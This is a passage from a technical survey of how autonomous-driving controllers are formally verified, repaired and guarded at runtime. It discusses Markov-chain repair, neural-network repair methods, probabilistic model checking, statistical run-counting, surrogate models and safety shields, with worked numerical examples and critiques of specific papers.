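Whether a repair makes the car safer depends on what the chain represents. If the controller picks its next move using the chain's probabilities, as in SRI International's design, changing a probability from 0.49 to 0.13 changes how the car drives. But if engineers fitted the chain to recordings of some other controller, such as a neural network, editing the chain changes only their description of that controller, so the edited chain would satisfy the formula but the car would drive exactly as before.

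Even a controller that uses the chain doesn't set every probability in it. The 0.89 probability of completing a move to the left depends partly on the vehicle and other drivers. The controller can carry out the repair $q = 0.06$, because it can always abandon a lane change and brake. The other repair, $q = -0.09$, requires 98% of moves to the left to succeed, which the controller can't simply ensure, because other drivers may not leave enough room. This would be a good reason to rule out negative values of $q$, although Ghosh and colleagues don't give it.

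When a driving controller fails the check, it usually makes more sense to change the policy, or the reward that produces it, than the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process, because those mostly describe the vehicle and the traffic. Changing the probabilities makes more sense for the wireless network in the 2018 paper. Ghosh and colleagues wanted the expected number of attempts needed to deliver a message to be at most 40, and the repair lowered the probabilities that nodes ignore a message by 0.045 and 0.04. An operator could presumably reprogram the nodes to do that, but a car's developer can't change how other people drive on a motorway.

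The SRI researchers partly address this by letting the user decide which transitions are "controllable", meaning that the repair may change them. According to the patent, the choice depends on the application, for example on which part of the car controller engineers can modify. This stops the optimiser from changing probabilities that obviously depend on the road. But the model checker can't verify that the user chose correctly, and marking a transition as controllable doesn't separate the controller's part of the 0.89 from the traffic's part. Splitting S1 could help, for instance into one state for a gap that is still open and another for a gap that has closed. The patent permits this kind of repair, but the lane-change example doesn't use it.

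Even a correct choice leaves a statistical problem, because the repaired controller visits different states. About 3.5% of encounters passed through S3 before the repair, and about 75% do afterwards. The chain's 90% chance of slowing down from S3 therefore mattered little before the repair but matters a lot after it, and if the patent's corrected weights were counts, that estimate would rest on only four encounters. If the true chance were 50%, the original controller would still have a 0.975 probability of reacting within two steps, but the repaired one's would be only 0.625.

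Other drivers may also behave differently around a car that brakes more often. To be sure a repair worked, engineers have to put it into the controller, record new traces, then build and check a new chain.

### From chains to neural networks

A neural network has no entry for 0.49 that an engineer could edit. Its behaviour depends on many numerical weights, and changing a few to fix one situation can alter its response in others.

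An early approach was to include the rules in training. Ghosh, Mercier and colleagues (2018), in *Trusted Neural Networks for Safety-Constrained Autonomous Control*, added a penalty $g$ for breaking a rule to the usual training error $\ell$, so that training minimises

$$\ell + \lambda g.$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the rule more weight. In one test, a small network learned to steer around an obstacle on a two-lane road. In its training data, the car took the correct action 80% of the time and each wrong action 10% of the time. Without the penalty, the network copied the mistakes. At the start, it gave a probability of about 0.1 to turning left off the road from the left lane. With $\lambda = 1$, that probability fell to 0.0093.

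The rule allowed no wrong turns, but a car that faced this choice 100 times, with a 0.0093 chance of a wrong turn each time, would have a 61% chance of making at least one. A larger $\lambda$ would lower the chance of a wrong turn further, but a penalty only discourages violations and doesn't rule them out.

The team also used TORCS, a car-racing simulator, to train a network with two outputs, one fitted to recorded driving and one to rules about steering away from the road's edge. There were no other cars on the track. Increasing $\lambda$, the weight given to the rules, improved both the steering predictions and a measure of danger, but training got worse when $\lambda$ was too high.

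Later methods correct a controller that has already been trained. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) pairs the network with a safety controller that takes over when it predicts danger. Each takeover provides an example of what the network should have done, and further training on these examples makes takeovers rarer. To limit side effects, the method looks for safe trajectories that the original network was most likely to produce. It needs a model of how the vehicle moves. If the takeovers stop, that is good evidence that the network is safe, but not proof.

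### Keeping what already works

Repeated retraining can fail to make progress because each round restores one safety property and undoes another. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) requires a repair to correct the controller's behaviour in one known dangerous state while preserving its proven safety on a separate set of states. The method needs a special kind of network in which each local piece of the controller's behaviour has its own weights. An engineer can then change one piece without rewriting the rest, but must still ensure that the change takes effect in the intended states.

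Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, tried to protect working behaviour in ordinary networks. They divide the possible starting states into small regions and use a verifier to find those from which the controller provably succeeds. They then try random changes to the network's weights to increase robustness in a failing region, rejecting any change that makes a sampled starting state in a protected region fail. Once repaired, a region is also protected.

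The tests used a simulated underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds, and Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The table compares the method with the same random search without protection.

| Task | Failing regions at first | Repaired with protection | Repaired without protection | Verified regions lost without protection |
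|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle | 896 | 730 (81.4%) | 730 (81.4%) | 9 of 141 |
| Mountain Car | 523 | 123 (23.5%) | 189 (36.1%) | 29 of 366 |

With protection, the repair lost no verified regions in either task. Protection did not reduce the number of repaired regions in the underwater task, but it reduced the number in Mountain Car by 66. Gradient ascent, which changes the weights in small steps in the direction of steepest improvement, repaired no regions in either task because every step it tried made a protected region fail the check.

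"Repaired" is a weaker claim than "verified". A region counts as repaired if 100 sampled starting states all succeed, which at 95% confidence can't rule out failures from up to 3% of the region. After the repair, the verifier could prove success for only 173 of the underwater vehicle's 2,000 regions, up from 141. The verifier is conservative, so many of the other regions may also succeed.

### Repair guided by the verifier

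A controller often makes the dangerous decision several steps before the crash. Suppose a car is 20 metres behind a truck, closing at 20 m/s, and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to match the truck's speed, so no action can prevent a collision, and a repair that changes only the last action before the crash comes too late.

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) uses the failed safety check to find the right moment to intervene. Its controllers are trained by gradient descent, like ordinary neural networks, but they divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and use one action throughout each cell.

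1. The verifier calculates, step by step, a set that contains every state the car could reach.
2. If the set touches a collision or a state from which a collision is known to be unavoidable, the program tries other actions at that step.
3. If no action leads to a safe continuation, the program goes back one step and looks for a continuation that is one step longer.
4. A solver chooses one action for each cell so that all the continuations work together, and prefers actions close to the original ones.
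5. The verifier starts again from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The method patches the controller in the affected cells and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the method returns as repaired is safe in the model for the number of steps checked, or forever if the set of reachable states stops growing. They also prove that the procedure always ends, though it may report that it found no repair.

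In one test, which resembles the slow-truck problem, a car with adaptive cruise control must not hit a vehicle ahead that travels at constant speed. The starting states covered about 96% of those from which a collision could be avoided. The method repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for an unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

| Method | Told which states make a collision unavoidable? | Time | Behaviour changed | Proved safe |
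|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kresse and colleagues | Yes | 2 seconds | 8.2% | Yes |
| Retraining with the verifier BBReach | Yes | 25 seconds | 96.9% | Yes |
| Retraining with the verifier NCubeV | Yes | 1,760 seconds | 47.8% | Yes |
| Kresse and colleagues, full braking as the only new action | No | 19 seconds | 12.6% | Yes |
| Retraining with STLGym | No | 47 seconds | 41.4% | No |

The NCubeV and STLGym rows use a different type of network, so the comparison isn't entirely even. Another patching method, REASSURE, changed only 1.2% of the behaviour, but it started from a network that was already safer, and NCubeV couldn't check the patched version.

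Another test, with a simulated car moving in two dimensions, shows why a failed check is hard to interpret. The original controller did nothing unsafe in 1,000 sampled runs, yet the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough to obtain a proof. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained rare faults that the sampling had missed or whether the verifier's calculation was too cautious, but the change was small enough that little is lost if it was unnecessary.

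This kind of repair changes the controller, but the proof still depends on the model of the road. In the cruise-control test, the vehicle ahead never brakes, so the proof doesn't cover cases where it does. The method also handles only rules about avoiding unsafe states or reaching a goal safely, without probabilities, so it can't handle the slow-truck rule, which includes a probability of 0.99. All the tests use systems with few variables, and Kresse and colleagues consider larger ones the most important challenge. Searching many steps ahead is also slow. In a smaller version of the cruise-control test, a repair took an average of 163 seconds when the program didn't record which states make a collision unavoidable, and 29 seconds when it learned them during the repair.

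## Checking neural-network controllers

An engineer can list all seven states of the lane-change chain, but not all the possible inputs to a neural network that drives from camera images. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take $256^{10000}$ forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. A chain would need a state for every image and a probability for every image that could follow it. Networks that receive measurements such as speeds and distances instead of images have the same problem on a smaller scale. Ten such inputs, rounded to ten values each, give 10 billion combinations, and checking only the rounded values would miss what the network does between them.

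There are four main ways around the full list. They differ in what engineers have to know beforehand and in what a pass means.

| Method | What it needs | What a pass means | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network inside a known MDP | A finite model of the traffic | The exact probability meets the bound | The MDP is accurate and the network has no memory |
| Test the network against a proved condition | Equations of motion and numerical inputs | The car never causes a collision in the model | Other cars stay within the model's physical limits |
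| Count successful runs | A simulator or test track | The failure rate is probably below a limit | The runs are independent and the scenarios representative |
| Fit a simpler model to the runs | A simulator with adjustable scenarios | Certain ranges of scenarios are probably safe | The same as for counting runs |

### Running the network inside a known model

If engineers already have an MDP of manageable size, the network only has to supply the choices. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, start a program in the MDP's initial state and ask the trained network how probable each action is there. The program adds the states to which those actions can lead and repeats the question in each of them until no new states appear. It then combines the two sets of probabilities:

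$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network chooses action $a$ in state $s$.

In one worked example, the network selects "up" with probability 0.3 and "down" with probability 0.7. "Up" leads to position B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, and "down" leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. Combining these probabilities gives an ordinary Markov chain that moves to B with probability 0.06, to C with $0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.52$, and to D with 0.42. The model checker Storm can solve this chain exactly.

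This removes the problem the lane-change MDP had with the three-step deadline. The MDP failed because one possible policy, staying in lane, reached only 0.99. A network that moves left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1 would reach $0.9 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.998 = 0.9989$ and pass.

The size of the network makes no difference to the method, because the program only asks for its outputs. Gross and Spieker tested it on three small games:

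| Game | Question | States | Answer, likeliest action only | Answer, all actions | Time, all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Does the player get across the road? | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 11 seconds |
| Avoidance | Does the player hit an obstacle within 100 steps? | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 22 minutes |
| Crazy Climber | Does a falling object ever hit the player? | 40,960 | 0 | 1 | 22 minutes |

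These networks assign a probability to each action and choose at random according to those probabilities. In Crazy Climber, the calculated probability of a collision is 0 when the check considers only the most likely action in each state, but 1 when it considers every action. This is probably because the check has no time limit, so the network eventually takes even a rarely chosen bad action. Developers often turn off the randomness when they deploy a network, so they need to check the version that will control the vehicle.

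Building the chain takes almost all of the time. In Avoidance it took about 0.085 seconds per state, and at that pace 10 billion states would take 27 years. States and actions also have to be discrete, and the network may use only the current state. A driving network that looks at the last few camera frames meets that condition only if the frames are part of the state. Other researchers divide continuous values into regions and analyse the network's behaviour across each one, but according to Gross and Spieker those methods scale badly to networks with many layers.

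### Testing the network against a proved condition

Engineers can use a model of how cars move to prove which actions are safe, then search for situations where the network chooses an unsafe one. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) did this in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* for a highway case study from ABZ 2025, a formal methods conference. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

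The model has two cars on one straight lane. The controlled car decides at least once every $T$ seconds and can always brake with a deceleration of at least $b$. The other car may change its acceleration at any moment, within the limits of its engine and its maximum braking deceleration $b_f$. Neither car reverses or exceeds a maximum speed.

Suppose the controlled car is behind. Let $g$ be the gap between the bumpers, $v$ the car's own speed and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. Braking immediately will prevent a crash if

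$$g > \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}.$$

Any other acceleration $a$ is safe if braking would still prevent a crash after $T$ seconds of it. Unless the car comes to a stop within that time, the condition becomes

$$g > \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} + \Big(\frac{a}{b} + 1\Big)\Big(\frac{aT^2}{2} + vT\Big).$$

When $a = 0$ and both cars can brake equally hard, this is the safe-distance formula used earlier for the German rule, with $T$ as the reaction time. The next table gives an example in which both cars travel at 20 m/s, $T$ is one second and the car in front can brake at 5 m/s².

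| Action | Gap needed if the car can count on braking at 5 m/s² | Gap needed if it can count on only 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | more than 0 m | more than 10 m |
| Hold speed | more than 20 m | more than 30 m |
| Accelerate at 5 m/s² | more than 45 m | more than about 61 m |

The proof is by induction. If braking would prevent a crash now, and the car takes only actions that meet the condition, then braking will still prevent a crash at the next decision, and so on for a trip of any length. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the case where the car is behind. The result holds for any values of $T$, $b$ and the other constants, so engineers can reuse it for a different car.

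The proof so far covers a rule for choosing actions, not a particular network. Prebet and colleagues then used NCubeV, a neural-network verifier, to search for states in which braking would still prevent a crash but the network picks an action that fails the condition. If there are none, the network can never drive into the car in front, at least in the model. Otherwise, NCubeV returns every region containing such states.

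The proof did not apply to the networks supplied with the case study. Under the written specification, braking always slows the car, but these networks' "brake" action only lowered a target speed by one step. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. Prebet and colleagues therefore trained two networks of their own that could brake, hold speed or accelerate directly.

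The first network learned to drive in ordinary traffic in highway-env, the simulator for the case study, and drove there without a fault. NCubeV listed the network's 14,917 unsafe regions in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking, and 3,593 crashes when the car in front made an emergency stop. The simulated drivers seldom brake hard, so the network had rarely encountered an emergency stop in training. In a separate test, the car in front braked hard in 1,000 runs, all started from states in which a crash was avoidable, and the network's car hit it in 996 of them.

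The second network was trained in traffic where other cars began an emergency stop with a probability of 15% at each decision. It was also smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, because the time NCubeV needs grows exponentially with network size. It completed 1,000 test runs with braking traffic and no crashes. NCubeV then ran for 1.9 hours and found 11,059 unsafe regions, from which simulations produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

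The clean test and the long list of regions are consistent. A thousand runs without a crash show, with 95% confidence, that the crash rate is below about 0.3% for starting states like those in the sample. NCubeV searches every state the model allows, including those that sampling seldom or never picks. The number of regions doesn't give a crash rate, because it doesn't measure how large the regions are or how often a car would enter them. The second network's lower count also doesn't show that it is safer, since its check covered up to five cars and made different assumptions about the brakes.

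Some of the crashes occurred because the simulator's time steps were too large. In 181 of the starting states in ordinary traffic and 40 of those with emergency stops, the car crashed even if it braked immediately, which the proof rules out. These crashes disappeared with smaller time steps, but in almost all of these states the network's choice of action still caused a crash.

The model covers only straight-line driving without lane changes, so it can't be used to check the lane-change half of the slow-truck rule. It also leaves out drivers who cut in, the case for which the distance rule needed an exception. In the model, the network receives exact positions and speeds. If there are cars beyond the one directly in front, the check also assumes that each of them is faster than the car behind it. A network that always braked would pass, because the proved property concerns only collisions.

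### Counting successful runs

If nobody can write down how a driving system and its surroundings behave, engineers can still run it many times and count. Suppose it succeeds with probability $p$ in each run. To claim with 95% confidence that $p$ exceeds 0.99, they need enough runs that a system with $p = 0.99$ would get through all of them less than 5% of the time:

$$0.99^n \leq 0.05, \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1.$$

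That gives 299 runs without a failure, the figure used earlier for the slow-truck rule. Each additional nine in the claimed probability requires about ten times as many runs, so 0.999 requires 2,995 and 0.9999 requires 29,956.

The test rejects many controllers that meet the bound. One that succeeds 99.5% of the time has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 runs. Engineers have to choose the plan before testing, because a team that starts again after every failure will eventually see 299 successes in a row from a controller that doesn't meet the bound.

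Estimating $p$ itself takes far more runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the observed success rate $\hat p$ differs from the true one by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05, so

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 18{,}444.4,$$

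or 18,445 runs. If each takes a minute, one computer needs almost 13 days, compared with five hours for 299. The number is so large partly because the inequality holds for every possible value of $p$ and takes no advantage of the fact that a good controller's success rate is close to 1.

Both calculations require independent runs, and their results hold only for the distribution of scenarios the runs came from. Suppose the car in front makes an emergency stop in one scenario out of 1,000, and the controller crashes every time it does. The controller's success rate is 0.999, so the claim that the rate exceeds 0.99 is true. About 74% of samples of 299 runs would contain no emergency stop. The first highway network resembled this controller, and its record in ordinary traffic would not show how safe it is on a road with more sudden stops.

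The runs also have to be "closed-loop", meaning that the controller's actions move the car and so change what happens next. Many tests of driving networks are "open-loop". The network is given a recording of a human drive, and its planned path counts as good if it stays close to the human's. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain that such a test never puts the network in the situations its own small errors would create. A temporal formula evaluated on the recording would check the human's driving rather than the network's.

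In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) combine counting with STL formulas. A regulator who can't look inside a controller writes the formulas, collects traces and calculates their robustness, then tells the designer which rules need work. The researchers tried this on a car in the video game Mario Kart, with 100 runs before and after retraining, and on TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied each rule.

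| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mario Kart: stay below 90 km/h | 30% | 83% |
| Mario Kart: return to the track within 60 steps | 8% | 99% |
| Mario Kart: don't accelerate until a sharp turn levels out | 87% | 95% |
| TurtleBot3: end sharp turns within 50 steps | 9% | 36% |
| TurtleBot3: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18% | 54% |
| TurtleBot3: move away from obstacles within 50 steps | 45% | 67% |

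The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. The paper reports 43.8, apparently because one caption lists a 53-point rise for the robot's turning rule, while the figures show a rise of 27.

Robustness measures how severe the violations were, which the percentages leave out. For the acceleration rule, fewer runs failed after retraining, but the average violation worsened from −1.56 to −2.13. The one run that still failed the track rule was as bad as the earlier failures. With 99 successes in 100 runs, the regulator can claim at 95% confidence only that the success rate is above about 95%, and even 100 out of 100 would support no more than 97%. The Mario Kart runs all used one track with nothing else on it, so they varied only in the network's random choices. Sakano and colleagues state that their method doesn't address rare events or how well the runs cover the possible situations.

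### Fitting a simpler model

A success rate doesn't show which scenarios are dangerous. One way to find out is to fit a surrogate, a simple model that predicts how the driving system will behave in a given scenario.

A surrogate can come with a guarantee. Suppose another car cuts in, and engineers can vary its speed and the gap it leaves. They run the driving system for many combinations of the two, record how close the cars come, and fit a formula (the surrogate) that predicts this distance. They then run 299 new, randomly chosen cut-ins. If every prediction is off by less than two metres, they can claim with 95% confidence that the same holds for more than 99% of such cut-ins. The cars should therefore stay apart whenever the formula predicts a distance of more than two metres, with exceptions making up less than 1% of all cut-ins.

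Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *QuantiVA*, use a surrogate to check complete driving systems. Properties they prove of the surrogate carry over to the real system with a probabilistic guarantee. They split the range of each scenario's parameters into safe parts, with guarantees of different strengths, and unsafe parts, each with a confirmed counterexample. Techniques from explainable AI help them decide where to split. They tested the method in simulated traffic on Interfuser, a driving system that combines data from several sensors. They certified five scenarios as safe and found three discrepancies in Interfuser's behaviour that they think ordinary safety testing could hardly detect.

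This kind of result is more useful to an engineer than a single percentage because it gives the conditions under which the system fails. But the permitted exceptions may be unevenly spread. In the invented example, they could all be among the most important cases, the cut-ins that leave the smallest gap. A certificate for five scenarios also doesn't cover any others.

### Checking what a language model writes

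A neural network that is too large to check can still generate a controller small enough to check. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked Llama2-7B, a long-outdated language model, for step-by-step instructions for driving tasks. A program turned each answer into a controller with a few states and combined it with a model of the junction. The model checker NuSMV then tested the result against 15 temporal formulas.

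For a right turn at traffic lights, the original instructions were to go forward on green, look for a car from the left, then look for a pedestrian on the right, and turn if there was none. NuSMV found a trace in which the light turned red and a car arrived from the left while the controller was checking for pedestrians. The controller then turned into the car's path without looking left again. Yang and colleagues argue that a human reviewer would be unlikely to notice this.

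The results were used as training data. Of two answers to the same task, the one whose controller satisfied more formulas counted as better, and further training used about 3,000 such comparisons. The share of formulas satisfied rose from 60% to 90%. In the driving simulator CARLA, the controllers also obeyed each of five sample rules more often than before.

The new instructions for the right turn check for cars and pedestrians in a single step, and the controller built from them passed all 15 formulas. However, they include observing the light but not waiting for green. Many countries forbid turning right on red, and a controller for one of them would need another formula. Ranking answers by the number of formulas satisfied counts every rule equally, a weakness it shares with SRI International's trust score. The ranking can also favor inaction, since a car that stops and never moves again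 satisfies all five sample rules.

NuSMV treated statements such as "there is a car from the left" as always correct. Yang and colleagues claim that the guarantee carries over to real roads because an object detector was about as accurate on real photographs as on simulated images. This doesn't follow, because a detector with equal accuracy in both settings also makes errors equally often in both, and the guarantee assumes there are none.

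### How far verification reaches in 2026

The proofs about networks in this section and the previous one all concern small networks with a few numerical inputs. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a February 2026 survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, reports that this is typical. Many tools accept only shallow or moderately deep networks of a simple feedforward type, in which signals pass straight from input to output. Robot controllers increasingly use transformers, the design behind language models, or diffusion models, which produce a plan by gradually removing noise from a random one. Researchers have only begun to verify either kind.

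The survey also shows what engineers give up when they choose a method that works on larger systems. Programs that calculate every state a vehicle could reach need an accurate model of its motion, and their successes have mostly been with simulated drones and simplified cars. Engineers can instead look for a barrier function, a formula whose value proves that the vehicle can't cross from safe states into unsafe ones. This method scales better but handles only a narrow range of properties, and when a network learns the function from examples, someone still has to prove that it is correct everywhere. Manganaris and colleagues expect progress to come from accepting weaker, probabilistic guarantees in order to check larger systems.

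End-to-end driving networks, which engineers train as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path, are the hardest to check. Guan and colleagues, whose main search covered work up to June 2026, found that most papers on these networks reported better test results but gave no formal guarantees, and that formal verification was much less developed than benchmarking.

Faster tools alone won't close that gap, because engineers also need a way to write the rule for a camera network. The highway condition compares the following distance with two speeds, but the network receives only pixels. To require it to brake whenever the distance is too short, engineers would need a formula that identifies the images in which this is the case, and no one knows how to write one. Many end-to-end networks produce an internal map of lanes and vehicles that a rule could refer to, but Guan and colleagues point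 out that even a correct map doesn't guarantee a safe action.

That leaves sampled runs and surrogates for these networks, and their results are only as reliable as the choice of scenarios. Guan and colleagues ask for confidence intervals on failure rates, which any team that counts its runs can calculate. Their survey covers published systems, and companies that operate driverless cars may have stronger, unreleased evidence.

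## Guarding each decision while the vehicle drives

A guard on the vehicle tests each action the controller proposes, and the car carries it out only if it passes.

Guards differ in what they do when a test fails. A monitor in the narrow sense only reports the violation, as Esterle and colleagues' program did with recorded traffic. A fallback manoeuvre replaces the controller's proposed action with a fixed response, such as braking in lane. A shield computes which actions are permitted in the current state and substitutes one of them. Suppose a network rates accelerating at 0.5, holding speed at 0.4 and braking at 0.1, and accelerating fails the test. A fallback would brake, whereas a shield could hold speed, the permitted action with the highest rating.

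### Computing a shield

Engineers can compute a shield from a Markov decision process before the car drives. For each state $s$ and action $a$, they calculate the best probability of satisfying the constraint that is still achievable after taking $a$:

$$x_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x_{s'},$$

where $x_{s'}$ is the maximum probability for the next state, calculated as before.

The shield permits the actions whose value reaches a threshold and blocks the rest.

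In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a car behind a truck can follow it or overtake, and the constraint is to get through the encounter without a collision. Following succeeds with probability 0.998. If the car pulls out and the next lane stays clear, it always passes safely. If a fast car comes up from behind, our car can go back behind the truck, which succeeds with probability 0.98, or press on, which succeeds with 0.90. The fast car appears in 15% of attempts in light traffic and 40% in heavy traffic, so the values of overtaking are

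$$0.85 \cdot 1 + 0.15 \cdot 0.98 = 0.997 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.60 \cdot 1 + 0.40 \cdot 0.98 = 0.992.$$

| Situation | Action | Best achievable probability | Threshold of 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the truck, light traffic | Follow | 0.998 | Permitted |
| | Overtake | 0.997 | Permitted |
| Behind the truck, heavy traffic | Follow | 0.998 | Permitted |
| | Overtake | 0.992 | Blocked |
| Pulling out, fast car behind | Go back | 0.98 | Below threshold |
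| | Press on | 0.90 | Below threshold |

In heavy traffic, the shield replaces "overtake" with "follow". In light traffic, it permits overtaking, but only because the calculation assumes that the car will go back if the fast car appears. A controller that always continued overtaking would have a probability of 0.985, so the shield has to stay active throughout the manoeuvre.

Once the fast car has appeared, both actions are below the threshold and the shield needs another way to choose. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits an action if

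$$\delta \times (\text{risk of the action}) \leq (\text{risk of the safest action}),$$

where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1 and a higher value is stricter. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may carry at most twice the smallest risk. Going back has a risk of 2% and pressing on 10%, so the shield permits only going back. This rule always leaves at least one action, though that action may still be dangerous. It also behaves oddly when the safest action carries no risk at all, because it then blocks every action with any risk, however tiny.

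A shield can also enforce a deadline if the state includes the number of steps remaining. In the lane-change MDP, with three steps remaining to react to the truck, moving left, moving right and staying in lane all have values of at least 0.99. With two steps remaining, the values are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, so a threshold of 0.99 permits only moving left.

### Small risks that add up

A threshold for each action doesn't guarantee the same probability for a whole trip. Suppose a trip includes two trucks in light traffic, and the probability of completing it without a collision must be at least 0.995. The probability of avoiding a collision is 0.997 when overtaking a truck and 0.998 when following it. The shield permits overtaking the first truck because the car could still follow the second, which gives $0.997 \times 0.998 \approx 0.99501$. At the second truck, the calculation covers only the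 rest of the trip, so the shield permits overtaking again. Overtaking both trucks gives $0.997^2 \approx 0.9940$, which is below the required 0.995.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar case to show that a shield may need to keep track of the risks the car has already taken. It also proves that no shield can guarantee a probability bound without interfering with some controller that already meets it.

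A simple example shows why. A vehicle meets truck A on half of its trips and truck B on the other half, overtaking either one always causes a collision, and the rule allows collisions on at most half of trips. A controller that overtakes only A or only B meets the rule, but one that overtakes both doesn't. If the shield blocks overtaking at either truck, it interferes with a controller that meets the rule. If it blocks neither, the controller that overtakes both can break the rule.

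A shield that blocks every action that could lead to a collision avoids this conflict. It guarantees that there will be no collisions and never interferes with a controller that was already safe. But it may block nearly everything, since in the truck example even following carries some risk. Heck and colleagues compromise by building up a shield gradually from recorded decisions. The bound holds throughout and the shield permits more actions as the record grows, but it can need a very large record.

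### What the guarantee depends on

The car has to start in a state where a safe action exists. If it is already too close to the truck to stop, the shield can only choose the least bad option. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard for simulated motorways that checks the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in two lanes. If only the gap to the vehicle directly ahead is too short, the car may slow down or change lane, which is essentially the slow-truck rule. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both too close and a lane change is also unsafe, the guard makes the car hold its speed. The paper's table marks this action as safe, even though the gap ahead is still too short and the car isn't braking.

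The guard also needs accurate information about the car's surroundings. Yan and colleagues take the other vehicles' exact positions from the simulator, which no real car can do. If a rule requires a gap of more than 30 metres and the sensors report 31 when the gap is 28, the guard will allow an action it should block. A guard that shares its sensors with the controller gives weak protection against perception errors, because one error, such as a missed pedestrian, can affect both.

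The shield that Prebet and colleagues tested works only while its surroundings, including other vehicles, behave as the model assumes, and it normally checks that they do. Their simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most situations. They relaxed the check so that it tested only whether braking could still prevent a crash.

Finally, each check has to finish in time. Jansen and colleagues do most of the calculation beforehand and store the shield as a lookup table. To keep the model small, they leave out whatever doesn't affect safety. For example, a robot taxi's model can leave out which pick-up points the taxi has already visited, which with 20 points divides the number of states by about a million. In their tests on Pac-Man and warehouse robots, the reduced models were at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full ones.

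A fast lookup doesn't help if the observation is old. At 20 m/s, a car is four metres past its observed position after a delay of 0.2 seconds. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis, develops shields that tolerate delayed observations and tests them in the driving simulator CARLA.

### Two car-following experiments

Prebet and colleagues turned the braking condition they had proved in KeYmaera X into two guards for their first highway network, the one that nearly always hit a hard-braking car. One guard replaced an unsafe action with a fallback. The other, a shield, chose the permitted action the network rated highest.

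| Controller, with the car in front braking hard | Runs with a crash | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 99.6% | 5.44 |
| Network with fallback | 0% | 16.47 |
| Network with shield | 0% | 16.47 |

The shield held the car's speed in 6.3% of time steps and the fallback system never did, but both earned the same reward, so the shield's extra freedom gained little here. In ordinary traffic the network alone scored 17.63, and Prebet and colleagues report that the shield matched the best result there too. By this measure the shield did not reduce progress, although reward measures only indirectly how quickly a car travels.

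In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) used guards called "safety cages" during training. These set a minimum braking force from time headway, which is the gap divided by the car's own speed, and time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres behind a truck and closing at 5 m/s, has a headway of one second, which requires at least half braking, and a time to collision of four seconds, which requires none. The car applies the strongest braking set by the headway rule, the collision rule or the network.

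In 5,000 training episodes of up to five minutes each, a network without cages had 30 collisions and one with cages had none. The researchers then switched the cages off and tested the networks in 120 simulated drives, ten hours in total. The tests included two smaller networks with deliberately poor settings.

| Network | Cages during training | Collisions in 120 tests | Shortest headway (seconds) | Average headway (seconds) |
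|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | No | 0 | 1.53 | 2.02 |
| Large | Yes | 0 | 1.69 | 2.02 |
| Small | No | 120 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Small | Yes | 0 | 0.79 | 2.03 |

The small network crashed in every test when trained without the cages and in none when trained with them, but the cages barely changed the large network's results. They also didn't make the cars drive too cautiously, since the average headway stayed close to the two-second target. The cages were off during the tests, so these results show what a network can learn from a guard. The evidence that the guard itself works comes from training, where there were 30 collisions without the cages and none with them.

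Both experiments used a single lane with one car to follow, where braking is nearly always a good response. They provide little evidence about lane changes or junctions, where stopping can be dangerous.

### Whether the guard is worth its cost

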